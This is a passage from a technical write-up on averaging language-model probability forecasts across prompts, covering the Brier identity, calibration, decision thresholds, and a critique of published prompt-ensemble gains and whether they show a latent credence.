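The guarantee for averaging compares the mean forecast's score with the average score of its members, which is the expected score of a prompt picked at random. But researchers who use a single prompt usually write it with some care, and perhaps try it on a few questions, rather than picking one at random. The mean forecast can do worse than such a prompt, and even when it does better, a simple adjustment to that prompt may do just as well.

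### Beating a fixed prompt

Let L̄ be the average member's Brier loss over a set of questions, D the average diversity, and L₁ the loss of a prompt fixed in advance. By the Brier identity, the mean forecast has a loss of L̄ − D, so it beats the fixed prompt when

D > L̄ − L₁.

The right side is the fixed prompt's advantage over the average member. If the prompt is no better than average, the mean beats it whenever the members disagree at all. If the prompt is better than average, the mean beats it only when the diversity D exceeds that advantage. D can be computed from the forecasts alone, but the advantage also depends on the outcomes, so a researcher who doesn't know the outcomes can't tell whether the mean will beat a particular prompt.

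On a single yes-or-no question, the mean never beats the best forecast. The outcome is 0 or 1, so all the forecasts are on the same side of it, and their mean can't be closer to it than the closest forecast is. Estimates of a quantity, however, can fall on both sides of the truth. Guesses of 1,100 and 1,300 pounds for an ox that weighs 1,200 average to the correct weight. With probabilities, the mean can beat every prompt only over several questions, and only if the best prompt changes between questions. The table shows two cases, each with two prompts and two events that both happen.

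| | First event | Second event | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, prompt A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Case 1, prompt B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Case 1, mean | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Case 2, prompt A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Case 2, prompt B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Case 2, mean | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.09 |

In both cases the average member has a loss of 0.13 and the diversity is 0.04, so the mean has a loss of 0.09. In case 1 neither prompt has an advantage, and the mean beats both. In case 2 prompt A has an advantage of 0.12, three times the diversity, so the mean does worse than prompt A. Telling the two cases apart requires the score of each prompt, because the average member's loss and the loss of the mean are the same in both.

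With two prompts there is a quick check. Let A and B be their losses, and let C be the average product of their errors. The loss of the mean is (A + B + 2C)/4, so the mean beats the first prompt when

B + 2C < 3A.

On yes-or-no questions the two errors always have the same sign, so C cannot be negative. Therefore, if one prompt has more than three times the loss of another, averaging the two equally never improves on the better prompt. In case 2, prompt B has 25 times the loss of prompt A.

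### Choosing the prompt in advance

Davis-Stober and colleagues allow for comparisons that fall between using the average member and using a fixed prompt as the benchmark. They call a crowd wise if its combined judgment has no greater expected squared error than an individual drawn from it, where the draw may favour some members over others. If the draw favours the more skilled members, a simple average is not always wise in this sense. In case 2, if a researcher picks prompt A with probability s, the expected loss is 0.25 − 0.24s, so the mean's loss of 0.09 is lower only if s is below two thirds.

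They also show that some weighted average always passes the test. By Jensen's inequality, it is enough to weight each prompt by its probability of being picked. If s is 0.8, picking a prompt has an expected loss of 0.058, while averaging with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.032. They conclude that combining judgments with suitable weights is almost always better than selecting the best member, unless someone can identify that member with certainty.

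Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody knows which prompts are better. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) proves, for a family of scores that includes the Brier score, that equal weights are the best constant weights if all members have the same expected score and every pair disagrees by the same expected amount. Case 1 meets these conditions. In case 2, putting all the weight on prompt A is best, but a researcher would need questions with known answers to discover that.

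The fixed prompt has to be chosen without looking at the test results. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and chance shifts each one's average score by about 0.005, independently of the others. The best of the ten on the test will then look about 0.008 better than it really is. The averaged prediction may therefore have been the better choice beforehand even if it loses to the top-scoring prompt, and beating that prompt is a stricter standard than most users need.

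### Pulling one prompt towards the middle

Averaging also makes extreme forecasts more moderate, since the mean always lies between the highest and lowest forecasts. If a prompt is overconfident, moderating its forecasts can improve its score even without other prompts.

Suppose a prompt gives 0.95 to fifty events, of which 40 happen, and 0.05 to fifty others, of which 10 happen. It favours the right answer 80% of the time but is much too confident, and its Brier loss is 0.1825. A second prompt favours the same answers with less confidence, giving 0.65 to the first fifty events and 0.35 to the others. Its loss is also 0.1825, because 0.65 is as far below 0.8 as 0.95 is above it. The mean forecasts are 0.8 and 0.2, with a loss of 0.16, so the ensemble beats both prompts. But we could get the same forecasts from the first prompt alone by moving each one a third of the way to 0.5.

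To apply this control in general, replace each forecast p from one prompt with

p + t(a − p),

where a is either 0.5 or the base rate, which is the overall frequency of the events, and t is the fraction of the distance to move. This is a weighted average of the prompt and an imaginary forecaster who always says a. With a = 0.5 and t = 1/2, the first prompt's loss falls from 0.1825 to about 0.166, although the imaginary forecaster knows nothing about any of the questions. The base rate is usually the better target when events are rare. If a tenth of the events happen, moving every forecast towards 0.5 will push most of them the wrong way.

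The researcher has to estimate t from separate questions with known answers. On those questions, the Brier loss is lowest when t equals the average of (p − a)(p − y) divided by the average of (p − a)². In the example, this gives 0.0675/0.2025, or one third. If the prompt is underconfident, t is negative and the forecasts move away from a. The researcher should also fit the same adjustment to the ensemble's mean, because otherwise only the single prompt benefits from the labelled questions.

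An ensemble can beat this control if the prompts disagree mainly on the questions where the first prompt is unreliable. Suppose the first prompt's favoured answer is right on 65 of 70 questions and on 15 of the other 30. The second prompt gives that answer a probability of 0.95 on each of the 70 and 0.35 on each of the 30. The mean then has a loss of about 0.129, because the second prompt adds information about which questions are hard. No single value of t brings the first prompt's loss below 0.16, because that prompt gives its favoured answer 0.95 on every question, whether or not the answer is reliable.

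### Better scores with worse calibration

The example of two forecasters who each saw one coin showed that averaging can improve the Brier score while harming calibration, and a second example shows where each effect comes from. Suppose two forecasters each see one of two independent signals, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The event has a probability of 0.9 if both signals are positive, 0.5 if one is, and 0.1 if neither is. A forecaster who sees a positive signal doesn't know the other signal, so the right forecast is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7. After a negative signal, the right forecast is 0.3.

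| Positive signals | How often | Forecasts | Mean forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| One | 1/2 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each forecaster is calibrated and has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. Their mean has a lower expected loss, 0.19, but it is not calibrated. The event happens 90% of the time when the mean is 0.7 and 10% of the time when it is 0.3. All of this calibration error arises when the forecasters agree, while averaging reduces the loss only when they disagree. A forecaster who says 0.7 has seen one positive signal and allows for an even chance that the other is negative. When both forecasters say 0.7, both signals are positive, but their mean is still 0.7.

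This loss of calibration is an instance of the theorem in Ranjan and Gneiting's *Combining probability forecasts* (2010). Ranjan and Gneiting recalibrate the mean by applying the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, fitted to past results. In the example, setting both parameters to 5 turns 0.7 into 0.90 and 0.3 into 0.10, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. This lowers the expected loss to 0.17, the best that anyone who had seen both signals could achieve.

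In this example the forecasts reveal the signals, so recalibration recovers everything the forecasters know. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, point out that forecasts usually carry much less information than the evidence behind them. Pooling the evidence would be ideal but is often impossible. A correction fitted once removes only the miscalibration averaged over the sample, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), which develops corrections that change over time.

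Krüger's paper shows how the same disagreement can improve the score and harm calibration. If a forecast p is the true probability, its expected Brier loss is p(1 − p). We can treat this as the loss that the forecast implies for itself, and call a forecaster overconfident if the actual loss is higher on average and underconfident if it is lower. For the mean forecast m,

m(1 − m) = (1/k) · Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + D.

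Disagreement therefore raises the mean's implied loss by D and, by the Brier identity, lowers its actual loss by D. If the members' actual and implied losses match on average, the mean is underconfident by 2D. In the example with two signals, the mean's implied loss is 0.23 and its actual loss is 0.19. The difference of 0.04 is twice the average diversity of 0.02.

The same subtraction works for members that are not calibrated. The mean's overconfidence equals the members' average overconfidence minus 2D. The prompt that gave 0.95 and 0.05 was overconfident by 0.135, and the more cautious wording was underconfident by 0.045, so their average overconfidence was 0.045. Their diversity, D, was 0.0225, so the mean's overconfidence was zero. By this measure, averaging brings overconfidence closer to zero only if the members' average overconfidence is greater than D. Gneiting and Ranjan similarly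 attribute much of the practical success of linear pools to overconfidence in the pooled forecasts.

### Better scores with costlier decisions

People often use a forecast to decide whether to act, but a better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better decision. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, tested this on 1,000 small artificial worlds. Each prompt gives the sizes of four groups in a population and the probability of some piece of evidence within each group. In one world, the groups have 67, 85, 9 and 79 members, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each size by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5. The event covers the first two groups, so its exact probability given the evidence is 110/158.5, or about 0.694.

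Chen and Li asked for the probability of the same event directly, through the Event interface, and as a distribution over two options, through the Choice interface. They tested Jev, a hosted decision service; Kev, an open model that assigns probabilities to supplied options; and the base and post-trained versions of the small language model Qwen3.5-4B. They knew the exact probability q, so they could calculate each report's expected loss instead of relying on a single random outcome.

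Jev's two reports differed by 0.19 on average, and averaging them removed 23% of their mean squared distance from q. Kev's differed by 0.06, and averaging removed 1%. Both reductions are relative to choosing one of the two interfaces at random, which is the only comparison the Brier guarantee covers. Although Kev's reports agreed more closely, they were less accurate, with an average distance of 0.29 from the exact probability, compared with 0.19 for Jev's.

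They then turned the probabilities into decisions. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer and c for declining to answer. The best rule is to answer yes when the probability is at least 1 − c, answer no when it is at most c, and otherwise decline. The table shows the average expected penalty when c is 0.10, so always declining would give 0.1000.

| Model | Event alone | Choice alone | Random choice of the two | Mean of the two |
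|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.0965 | 0.1705 | 0.1335 | 0.0989 |
| Kev | 0.1670 | 0.1579 | 0.1624 | 0.1528 |
| Qwen, base | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.1000 |
| Qwen, post-trained | 0.2545 | 0.2326 | 0.2435 | 0.1906 |

For Jev, averaging lowers the cost by 0.0346 compared with picking an interface at random, but raises it by 0.0024 compared with using Event every time (95% interval 0.0008 to 0.0041). Averaging also requires two queries instead of one. When Chen and Li used the second query to repeat the Event request and averaged the two answers, the cost was 0.0964, lower than for the mean of the two interfaces. For Kev and the post-trained Qwen, the mean has a lower cost than either interface, but always declining would have had an even lower one.

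The comparison with Event doesn't show that averaging was a mistake for Jev, because a user would have had to know in advance which interface was better. Someone who had settled on Choice would have gained a lot by averaging. The ranking varies at other penalties for declining. The mean had a slightly lower loss than Event when the penalty was 0.05, but a higher loss at 0.20 (0.2028 against 0.1853) and at 0.40 (0.3302 against 0.3109). Chen and Li planned these averaging comparisons after collecting the data. Also, worlds with four groups are far simpler than most questions people ask a model.

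In the world described above, averaging improves the expected Brier score but raises the expected penalty for the decision. Jev reported 0.84 through Event and 0.97 through Choice. With c at 0.10, Jev declines on the first report, for a penalty of 0.10, and answers yes on the second, which is wrong with a probability of 0.306. Picking an interface at random would give an expected penalty of 0.203. The mean report is 0.905, just high enough for a yes, so its expected penalty is 0.306. Its expected Brier loss is still 0.0042 lower than the average of the two reports' losses, as the identity implies.

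This is possible because the decision depends on which side of a threshold the forecast falls on. Averaging can move a report across the threshold the wrong way while bringing it closer to the truth than the two reports were on average. Chen and Li prove that the effect depends on the true probability as well as on the reports. If both reports lead to the same action, averaging changes nothing. If one report leads to accepting and the other to declining, and their mean leads to declining, averaging always saves money compared with picking one of the two reports at random.

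The problem remains even when the reports are accurate. Suppose the true probability is 0.08, the reports are 0.08 and 0.16, and the penalty for declining is 0.10. The first report leads to answering no, with an expected penalty of 0.08, and the second leads to declining, so choosing between them at random has an expected penalty of 0.09. Their mean, 0.12, leads to declining and a penalty of 0.10, although averaging improves the expected Brier loss by 0.0016. Chen and Li use a similar construction to show that averaging can be worse than a random choice however accurate the reports are, even when both beat always declining. The extra penalty shrinks as the reports approach the true probability.

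Chen and Li use an established result on scoring rules to show that, for this rule, the expected Brier loss equals the expected cost of decisions averaged over all values of c from 0 to 0.5. The average cost over this range therefore can't be higher for the mean report than for a randomly chosen interface, although it can be higher at individual values of c. On a grid of 99 values, Jev's mean report had a lower cost at 82, a higher cost at 16 and the same cost at one. Kev's had a lower cost at 62 and a higher cost at 32.

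In 25 combinations of model and cost of declining, the mean did worse than a random choice, and both did better than always declining. In every one, the 95% interval for the difference between the mean and the random choice included zero. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that averaging is harmful at any particular cost when the forecasts are useful. The algebra shows only that it can be, so someone who knows the cost of declining should test the average at that cost.

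Reasoning, like averaging, can improve the score and worsen the decision. In a small follow-up, Chen and Li let the post-trained Qwen reason before answering. On the 12 worlds where they could compare reports of the full distribution, reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the truth and lowered the Brier loss. But with reasoning the model was confident enough to answer every time, and its expected cost at c = 0.10 rose from 0.10 to 0.39. At c = 0.40, reasoning lowered the cost.

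### Comparing an ensemble with a larger model

One could also spend the same resources on a single better forecaster instead of averaging several. In 2022, Abe and colleagues compared these two options for deep ensembles, which average neural networks trained separately from different random starting points. Researchers had thought that the diversity of these ensembles not only improved their score but also made their uncertainty estimates more reliable and their predictions more robust on unfamiliar images.

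An ensemble of four copies of an image classifier, ResNet-18, and one larger network both had a Brier score of 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on a newly collected, harder set. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 also tended to occur on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary set and 0.76 on the new one, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles of equal performance. The ensemble's gain over its average member was mathematically guaranteed, but a single larger network could achieve nearly the same improvement.

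A network's performance on unfamiliar images is largely predictable from its performance on familiar ones. If diversity gave ensembles extra resilience, they would do better on unfamiliar images than this relationship predicts. The ensembles tested did not, whether measured by accuracy, the log score or the Brier score, and this included ensembles that mixed different network designs.

Abe and colleagues also found that disagreement between the networks in their ensembles added little information about whether an image was unfamiliar, beyond the individual networks' own uncertainty. Networks in an ensemble disagree more about unfamiliar images, which some researchers had taken as a sign that disagreement detects unfamiliarity. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. For a prompt ensemble,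 the control that pulls one prompt towards the middle can help show whether disagreement between wordings is similarly uninformative.

They did not conclude that people should stop using ensembles. Averaging is a simple and reliable way to improve a network, and training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult. They limited their conclusions to neural networks and expected many of the results to depend on the networks having enough capacity to fit their training data.

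*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) explains mathematically why one larger network can match an ensemble, using simplified networks with random internal features. The variance of such a network's predictions is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features, so one network with M times as many features has about the same variance as the average of M separate networks. In the paper's experiments with ordinary neural networks, ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters also performed about equally well.

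## Checking published prompt-ensemble gains

When a study reports that averaging over prompts improved a score, some of the improvement may have been guaranteed. To tell how much, a reader needs to know what the researchers averaged, which metric improved, what they compared the ensemble with, and how large the improvement was.

### Three classes of gain

A gain is guaranteed if the researchers averaged probabilities, used a convex score such as the Brier or log score, and compared the ensemble with the average score of its own prompts. The same holds for the geometric pool under the log score.

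If the score and the averaging match in this way but a study compares the ensemble with one particular prompt, such as the default or the best, the gain is only partly guaranteed. It equals the ensemble's guaranteed gain over the prompts' average loss, L̄, minus that prompt's own advantage over L̄. Separating these two amounts requires L̄, which many studies omit, or, for the Brier score, the diversity.

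A gain is not covered if the metric is accuracy, calibration error or a measure of ranking, or if the researchers combined votes.

### Four studies

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven models that read images and text on whether they could identify unsafe inputs from two benchmarks, UnsafeBench and HoliSafe-Bench. Each of 15 prompt wordings told the model to begin its answer with U or S. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of those two tokens and averaged the results.

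*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* concerns models that control a simulated robot. A model's confidence is the average probability of the tokens that encode its first action, and the outcome is whether the robot completes the task. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 rephrasings of each instruction, and the ensemble's confidence is the mean over these rephrasings. The robot always acted on the original instruction.

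Two older studies used models much weaker than today's best. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) used BERT, a model that fills in missing words, to complete facts such as who developed DirectX. They averaged log-probabilities over several prompts and rescaled, which gives the geometric pool. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) combined the answers of Flan-T5, a small model, over different templates and worked examples. One task was to sort sentences from party manifestos into eight topics.

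| Study | Averaged | Compared with | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 15 probabilities | Average prompt | Log loss fell from 1.390 to 0.624 on UnsafeBench | Guaranteed |
| Weng and colleagues | 15 probabilities | Best prompt in hindsight | Lower log loss in 13 of 14 cases | Partly guaranteed |
| Weng and colleagues | 15 probabilities | Best prompt in hindsight | Lower calibration error in 10 of 14 cases | Not covered |
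| *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* | 20 confidences | Original instruction | Lower Brier loss in 11 of 12 cases, by at most 0.011 | Partly guaranteed |
| *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* | 20 confidences | Original instruction | Lower calibration error in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 40% | Not covered |
| Jiang and colleagues | Log-probabilities from three prompts | Best prompt on training facts | Accuracy rose from 31.6% to 35.9% | Not covered |
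| Li and colleagues | Probabilities over templates | One template | On manifestos, calibration error fell from 0.476 to 0.366 and F1, a measure of accuracy, from 13.0 to 11.7 | Not covered |

### Gains over the average prompt

Weng and colleagues publish the average log loss of the 15 prompts for each model, so the guaranteed gain can be calculated by subtraction. The next table shows their figures averaged over the seven models.

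| Forecast | Log loss, UnsafeBench | Log loss, HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 prompts | 1.390 | 1.795 |
| One prompt, drawn at random beforehand | 1.218 | 1.528 |
| Prompt with the lowest loss on training data | 0.982 | 1.407 |
| Best prompt in hindsight | 0.968 | 1.057 |
| Mean of the 15 probabilities | 0.624 | 0.743 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Averaging the prompts' predictions improves the log score over that of the average prompt by 0.766 on UnsafeBench and 1.052 on HoliSafe-Bench. The researchers note that Jensen's inequality fully accounts for the improvement. Its size reflects how heavily the log score penalizes confident errors.

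The study does not report Brier scores, but it does report that the standard deviation of the 15 probabilities for an input averages between 0.156 and 0.299, depending on the model and benchmark. The diversity is the average of the squared standard deviations, which is never less than the square of their average. The Brier gain over the average prompt must therefore be at least 0.024 where the average standard deviation is smallest and at least 0.089 where it is largest. Calculating the gain exactly would require the average squared standard deviation or the individual predictions.

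Two gains from earlier sections are also of the guaranteed kind. Alur and colleagues compared the mean of ten runs with one run picked at random, and Chen and Li compared the mean of two ways of asking with one of the two picked at random.

### Gains over a default or best prompt

For Qwen3-VL-8B on UnsafeBench, the average prompt has a log loss of 1.600, the best prompt has 1.218 and the ensemble has 0.623. The guaranteed gain of 0.977 is larger than the best prompt's 0.382 advantage over the average, so the ensemble beats the best prompt by 0.595. The best prompt beats the ensemble only for Qwen3-VL-30B on HoliSafe-Bench, by 0.191, because it is 0.791 better than average and the guaranteed gain is 0.600.

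The ensemble beat the best prompt in 13 of 14 cases, but many of these prompts were poor. In eight cases, even the best one had a higher log loss than a constant forecast of 0.5. Some prompts also ranked well on log loss for the wrong reason. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the prompt with the lowest loss on the training data gave the wrong answer on 58.7% of inputs, against 30.8% for the median prompt. Its loss was lowest because only 28.9% of its errors had more than 90% confidence, against 70.6% for the median prompt.

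The ensemble's lead over a particular prompt also depends on the mix of questions. Weng and colleagues reweighted the UnsafeBench results as if only 10% of inputs were unsafe. For one model, MiniCPM-V-4.5, the prompt selected on training data then had a lower log loss than the ensemble. No reweighting could have made the ensemble's log loss higher than the prompts' average log loss.

The robot study reports L̄, the average score of randomly chosen single rephrasings, only in a graph, so it gives no number for separating the two parts of its gain. With OpenVLA, one of its four models, the Brier loss on the Spatial task set fell from 0.1498 under the original instruction to 0.1449 for the ensemble. If the original instruction was exactly as good as the average rephrasing, the diversity was 0.0049, a typical deviation of 7 percentage points, and the guarantee explains the whole gain. If the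 diversity was 0.010, the average rephrasing scored 0.0051 worse than the original, and averaging more than offset that difference.

The rephrasings often changed the action as well as the confidence. OpenVLA's first movement under a rephrasing exactly matched its first movement under the original instruction in only 10% to 43% of comparisons, depending on the set of tasks. Many of the averaged confidences were therefore for actions the robot never took. The guarantee still applies because every forecast is scored against the same outcome, but the forecasts are harder to treat as repeated measurements of one underlying confidence.

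When two prompts are close in quality, their forecasts need to differ only modestly for the averaged forecast to beat the better prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) estimates that a prompt written with Anthropic's prompt generator improved the Brier score by 0.004 over a control prompt. The better prompt's score is therefore 0.002 better than the mean of the two scores. Averaging the two prompts' forecasts would beat the better prompt if the forecasts typically differed by more than about 9 percentage points.

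### Gains in accuracy and calibration

Jiang and colleagues found that more prompts did not always help. With the larger version of BERT and a mix of hand-written prompts and prompts taken from Wikipedia, accuracy was 39.4% with the best prompt, 40.6% with the best three and 38.4% with the best five. The averaging guarantee would have applied to their ensembles' log scores, but they reported only accuracy.

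In Li and colleagues' manifesto results, averaging over templates improved the model's calibration but made its answers slightly worse. A majority vote also lowered F1, to 11.5, and hardly changed the calibration error. The study's summary figures are more favourable, partly because its tables compare the original model with the best of several ensembles, which the researchers chose using the test results.

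Some of the study's calibration figures also need explaining. On a set of film reviews, the researchers report an accuracy of 94.7%, a log loss of 0.147 and a calibration error of 0.907 for the model without worked examples. That log loss implies an average confidence of at least 86%. In any bin, accuracy and confidence can differ by no more than the total amount by which they fall short of 100%. Averaged across bins, this limits the standard calibration error to about 0.19. The researchers may have used a different calculation, so their calibration gains are hard to compare with those of other studies.

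A lower log loss doesn't imply a lower calibration error. For Qwen3-VL-30B on UnsafeBench, Weng and colleagues found that the ensemble had a slightly lower log loss than the prompt selected on training data (0.623 against 0.629) but a higher calibration error (0.120 against 0.099).

If the guarantee does not explain these gains, three likely sources are moderating overconfident forecasts, cancelling errors specific to a wording, and using labelled data to choose or weight prompts. The first two can also explain why an ensemble beats a default prompt on a convex score.

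### Moderating overconfident forecasts

The prompts in the safety study were very overconfident. Weng and colleagues found that in each of the 14 cases, the prompt with the median log loss had an average confidence 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points above its accuracy. With Gemma-3-12B on UnsafeBench, the median prompt was right 74.9% of the time but had an average confidence of 99.1%.

A simple calculation shows how much of the ensemble's success moderation could explain. Keep the median prompt's answers, but replace every confidence with the prompt's overall accuracy. For Gemma, a constant confidence of 0.749 gives a log loss of

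−0.749 ln 0.749 − 0.251 ln 0.251 ≈ 0.563,

which is better than the ensemble's 0.654. The same replacement beats the 15-prompt ensemble in nine of the 14 cases. It does require knowing the prompt's accuracy, which comes from labelled answers, whereas the ensemble needs no labels.

The researchers ran a fairer version of this control. They used only training data to choose one prompt together with a function that adjusts its probabilities. This single adjusted prompt had a lower log loss than the plain ensemble in 11 of 14 cases and used one query per input instead of 15. They also mention CAPE, an earlier ensemble method. The CAPE paper reports that adjusting the temperature of individual prompts could produce a lower calibration error than the unadjusted ensemble.

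Weng and colleagues compared 13 label-free ways of combining the prompts, and the plain mean of the probabilities had the lowest log loss in 12 of 14 cases. Averaging the log-odds (the geometric pool), which keeps forecasts more extreme when some of the prompts are nearly certain, had the lowest log loss only once and an average rank of 9.8. The pool's guarantee therefore doesn't make it the better choice when prompts are this overconfident.

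Li and colleagues obtained their lowest calibration errors with a rule that moderates forecasts even more than the mean does. It takes the highest probability that any prompt gives to each answer and rescales the results to sum to one. With two possible answers, let a be the highest forecast for one of them and c the lowest. The rule gives a/(1 + a − c), and

a/(1 + a − c) − 1/2 = ((a + c)/2 − 1/2) / (1 + a − c).

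With two prompts, (a + c)/2 is the mean of their forecasts. The rule pulls this mean towards 0.5, more strongly the more the forecasts disagree. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, the mean is 0.75 and the rule gives 0.69. On the manifesto task, which has eight answers rather than two, the calibration error was 0.268 under this rule and 0.366 under the mean. The researchers also credit this smoothing for the rule's success.

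Moderation explains the robot study less completely. Averaging over the rephrasings does not change their overall level of confidence. If OpenVLA's calibration error came mainly from being too confident overall, the ensemble could have reduced it only if the rephrasings produced lower confidence than the original instruction. That is plausible, since developers had fine-tuned the models on this benchmark's tasks and the new wordings were less familiar. A single rephrasing might then provide much of the same benefit. Comparing the average confidence under the original instruction and under the rephrasings would show whether confidence fell, but the study does not tabulate the average for the rephrasings.

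Another control is a constant forecast equal to the success rate. OpenVLA completed 82.8% of the Spatial tasks, so forecasting 0.828 every time would have given a Brier loss of 0.142, slightly lower than the ensemble's 0.145. The constant forecast beats the ensemble in nine of the 12 combinations of model and task set. Nobody could have known the exact success rates beforehand, but the comparison shows that the ensemble's confidence added little information about which attempts would succeed.

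### Cancelling errors specific to a wording

The robot study suggests a different explanation for its gains, that averaging cancels noise from word choice. Ranking measures can help test this kind of explanation, because moving every forecast towards 0.5 by the same fraction doesn't change their order. If an ensemble ranks the inputs better than its individual prompts do, this moderation cannot be the whole reason for its gains.

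In the safety study, the ensemble had a higher AUC-ROC than the average prompt in 13 of 14 cases. On UnsafeBench, the ensemble raised AUC-ROC from 0.691 to 0.761 with MiniCPM-V-4.5 and from 0.634 to 0.708 with Llama-3.2-11B. The ensemble beat the median prompt in only nine cases, so some of this improvement comes from offsetting a few prompts that ranked inputs no better than chance. But it did beat the median prompt for both of these models on UnsafeBench.

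Comparing an adjusted ensemble with an adjusted single prompt also helps separate the two explanations, because both have had their overconfidence reduced. Weng and colleagues fitted both adjustments on UnsafeBench training data. On the UnsafeBench test data, the single prompt had the lower log loss for all seven models, averaging 0.546 against the ensemble's 0.566. On HoliSafe-Bench, without refitting, the ensemble had the lower log loss for six of the seven, and its average across all seven was 0.651 against 0.680. A plausible reason is that each prompt's errors changed between benchmarks, which made the single prompt's adjustment a poor fit, while some of the changes cancelled when the ensemble averaged its 15 prompts. With only two benchmarks, the evidence for this is only suggestive.

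Different wordings can also succeed on different questions. Jiang and colleagues tested a mixture of hand-written and Wikipedia prompts on the smaller version of BERT. The best single prompt for each relation completed 31.6% of the facts, but 52.6% were completed by at least one prompt in the mixture. An ensemble can recover some of the facts that a single prompt misses, although a larger number of wrong prompts can outweigh a few correct ones.

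### Choosing and weighting prompts with labelled data

The main improvement that Jiang and colleagues report, from 31.1% with hand-written prompts to 39.6%, combines several changes. Choosing the best prompt for each relation from the mixture, using separate training facts, raised the score to 31.6%. Averaging the best three raised it to 35.9%. Learning weights for the whole set of prompts from the same training facts raised it to 39.6%. This last step added 3.7 points, but it also used more prompts, so the weights may not account for all of that gain.

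The learned weights were often far from equal. For the relation between people and their religions, the prompt "x who converted to y" received a weight of 0.615, and the next two received 0.190 and 0.110. The weights also transferred between models. With weights learned on the larger BERT, the smaller one reached an accuracy of 40.1%, slightly above the 39.6% it reached with its own. The weights learned from the training facts therefore partly reflect which wordings suit the task, not only how one model responds to them.

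Bayesian Prompt Ensembles, a method that Tonolini and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies learned weights to probabilities. According to *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), it chooses the weights wᵢ that maximise

Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢ ln pᵢⱼ − Σᵢ wᵢ ln wᵢ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability that prompt i gives to the right answer on labelled example j. The second term favours even weights. The solution makes each weight proportional to e^(−Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is the prompt's average log loss on the labelled examples. Two prompts with losses of 0.6 and 1.0 therefore receive weights of about 0.6 and 0.4.

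If the prompts have the same losses on new questions, the weighted average of their losses is 0.76, compared with a plain average of 0.80. That reduction of 0.04 comes from the labelled examples. Convexity guarantees only that the weighted forecast's loss will be no higher than 0.76, so part of any gain over the plain average of 0.80 would be guaranteed. The objective scores each prompt separately, so it does not favour prompts whose errors offset one another. Two prompts with the same loss receive the same weight even if one is a copy of a third.

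## Deciding whether the gain is evidence of a latent credence

When a model gives different probabilities under different prompts, their average has a better Brier score than the individual probabilities do on average. This is true whether or not the model has a latent credence, so the gain isn't evidence either way.

### The likelihood argument

A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first than under the second. Philosophers of statistics call this the law of likelihood. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the model has a latent credence, and H₀ the hypothesis that it has none. Bayes' theorem then gives

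odds after the result = odds before the result × P(result | H₁) / P(result | H₀),

where the odds are those of H₁ against H₀. If a medical test comes out positive for every patient, sick or well, the fraction is 1, and a positive result should leave a doctor's opinion where it was.

Averaging over prompts is a test of this kind. Suppose someone gives H₁ a probability of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7, and four wordings of a question then yield 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. By the Brier identity, the mean forecast must have a lower loss than the average loss of the four forecasts. This is true wherever the forecasts came from, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds remain 3 to 7.

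Averaging improves the score unless the wordings all agree, so a gain shows only that they disagreed. This doesn't help us choose between the hypotheses, because disagreement could come from errors in reporting the credence (H₁) or from the model's sensitivity to wording (H₀).

A large gain might seem more telling than a small one. Under the Brier score, however, the size of the gain is just the diversity of the forecasts, which a researcher can calculate before learning any outcome. For either hypothesis H,

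P(forecasts and gain | H) = P(forecasts | H) × 1.

Anything the gain could reveal about the model is therefore already in the forecasts. Their spread may be relevant, but a large spread is probably evidence against a latent credence, contrary to what people expect. Suppose H₁ gives an 80% chance that the forecasts from different wordings of a question will have a standard deviation below 0.1, because each wording reports the credence fairly accurately, while H₀ gives only a 40% chance. A standard deviation of 0.1 or more, which means a Brier gain of at least 0.01, then has a probability of 0.2 under H₁ and 0.6 under H₀. Observing it would lower the odds of H₁ from 3:7 to 1:7. These figures are invented, but anyone who thinks that prompts report a credence accurately should expect small gains. Small gains don't establish a credence either, since a program that always answers 0.5 has no spread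 and therefore no gain.

Under the log score, the gain from the ordinary mean depends on the outcome. It is usually larger when the mean forecast favored the wrong outcome, so it would be odd to treat a larger gain as stronger evidence of a belief.

### Gains without a common credence

The argument predicts that forecasts with no credence behind them will gain from averaging too, and several controls show how much.

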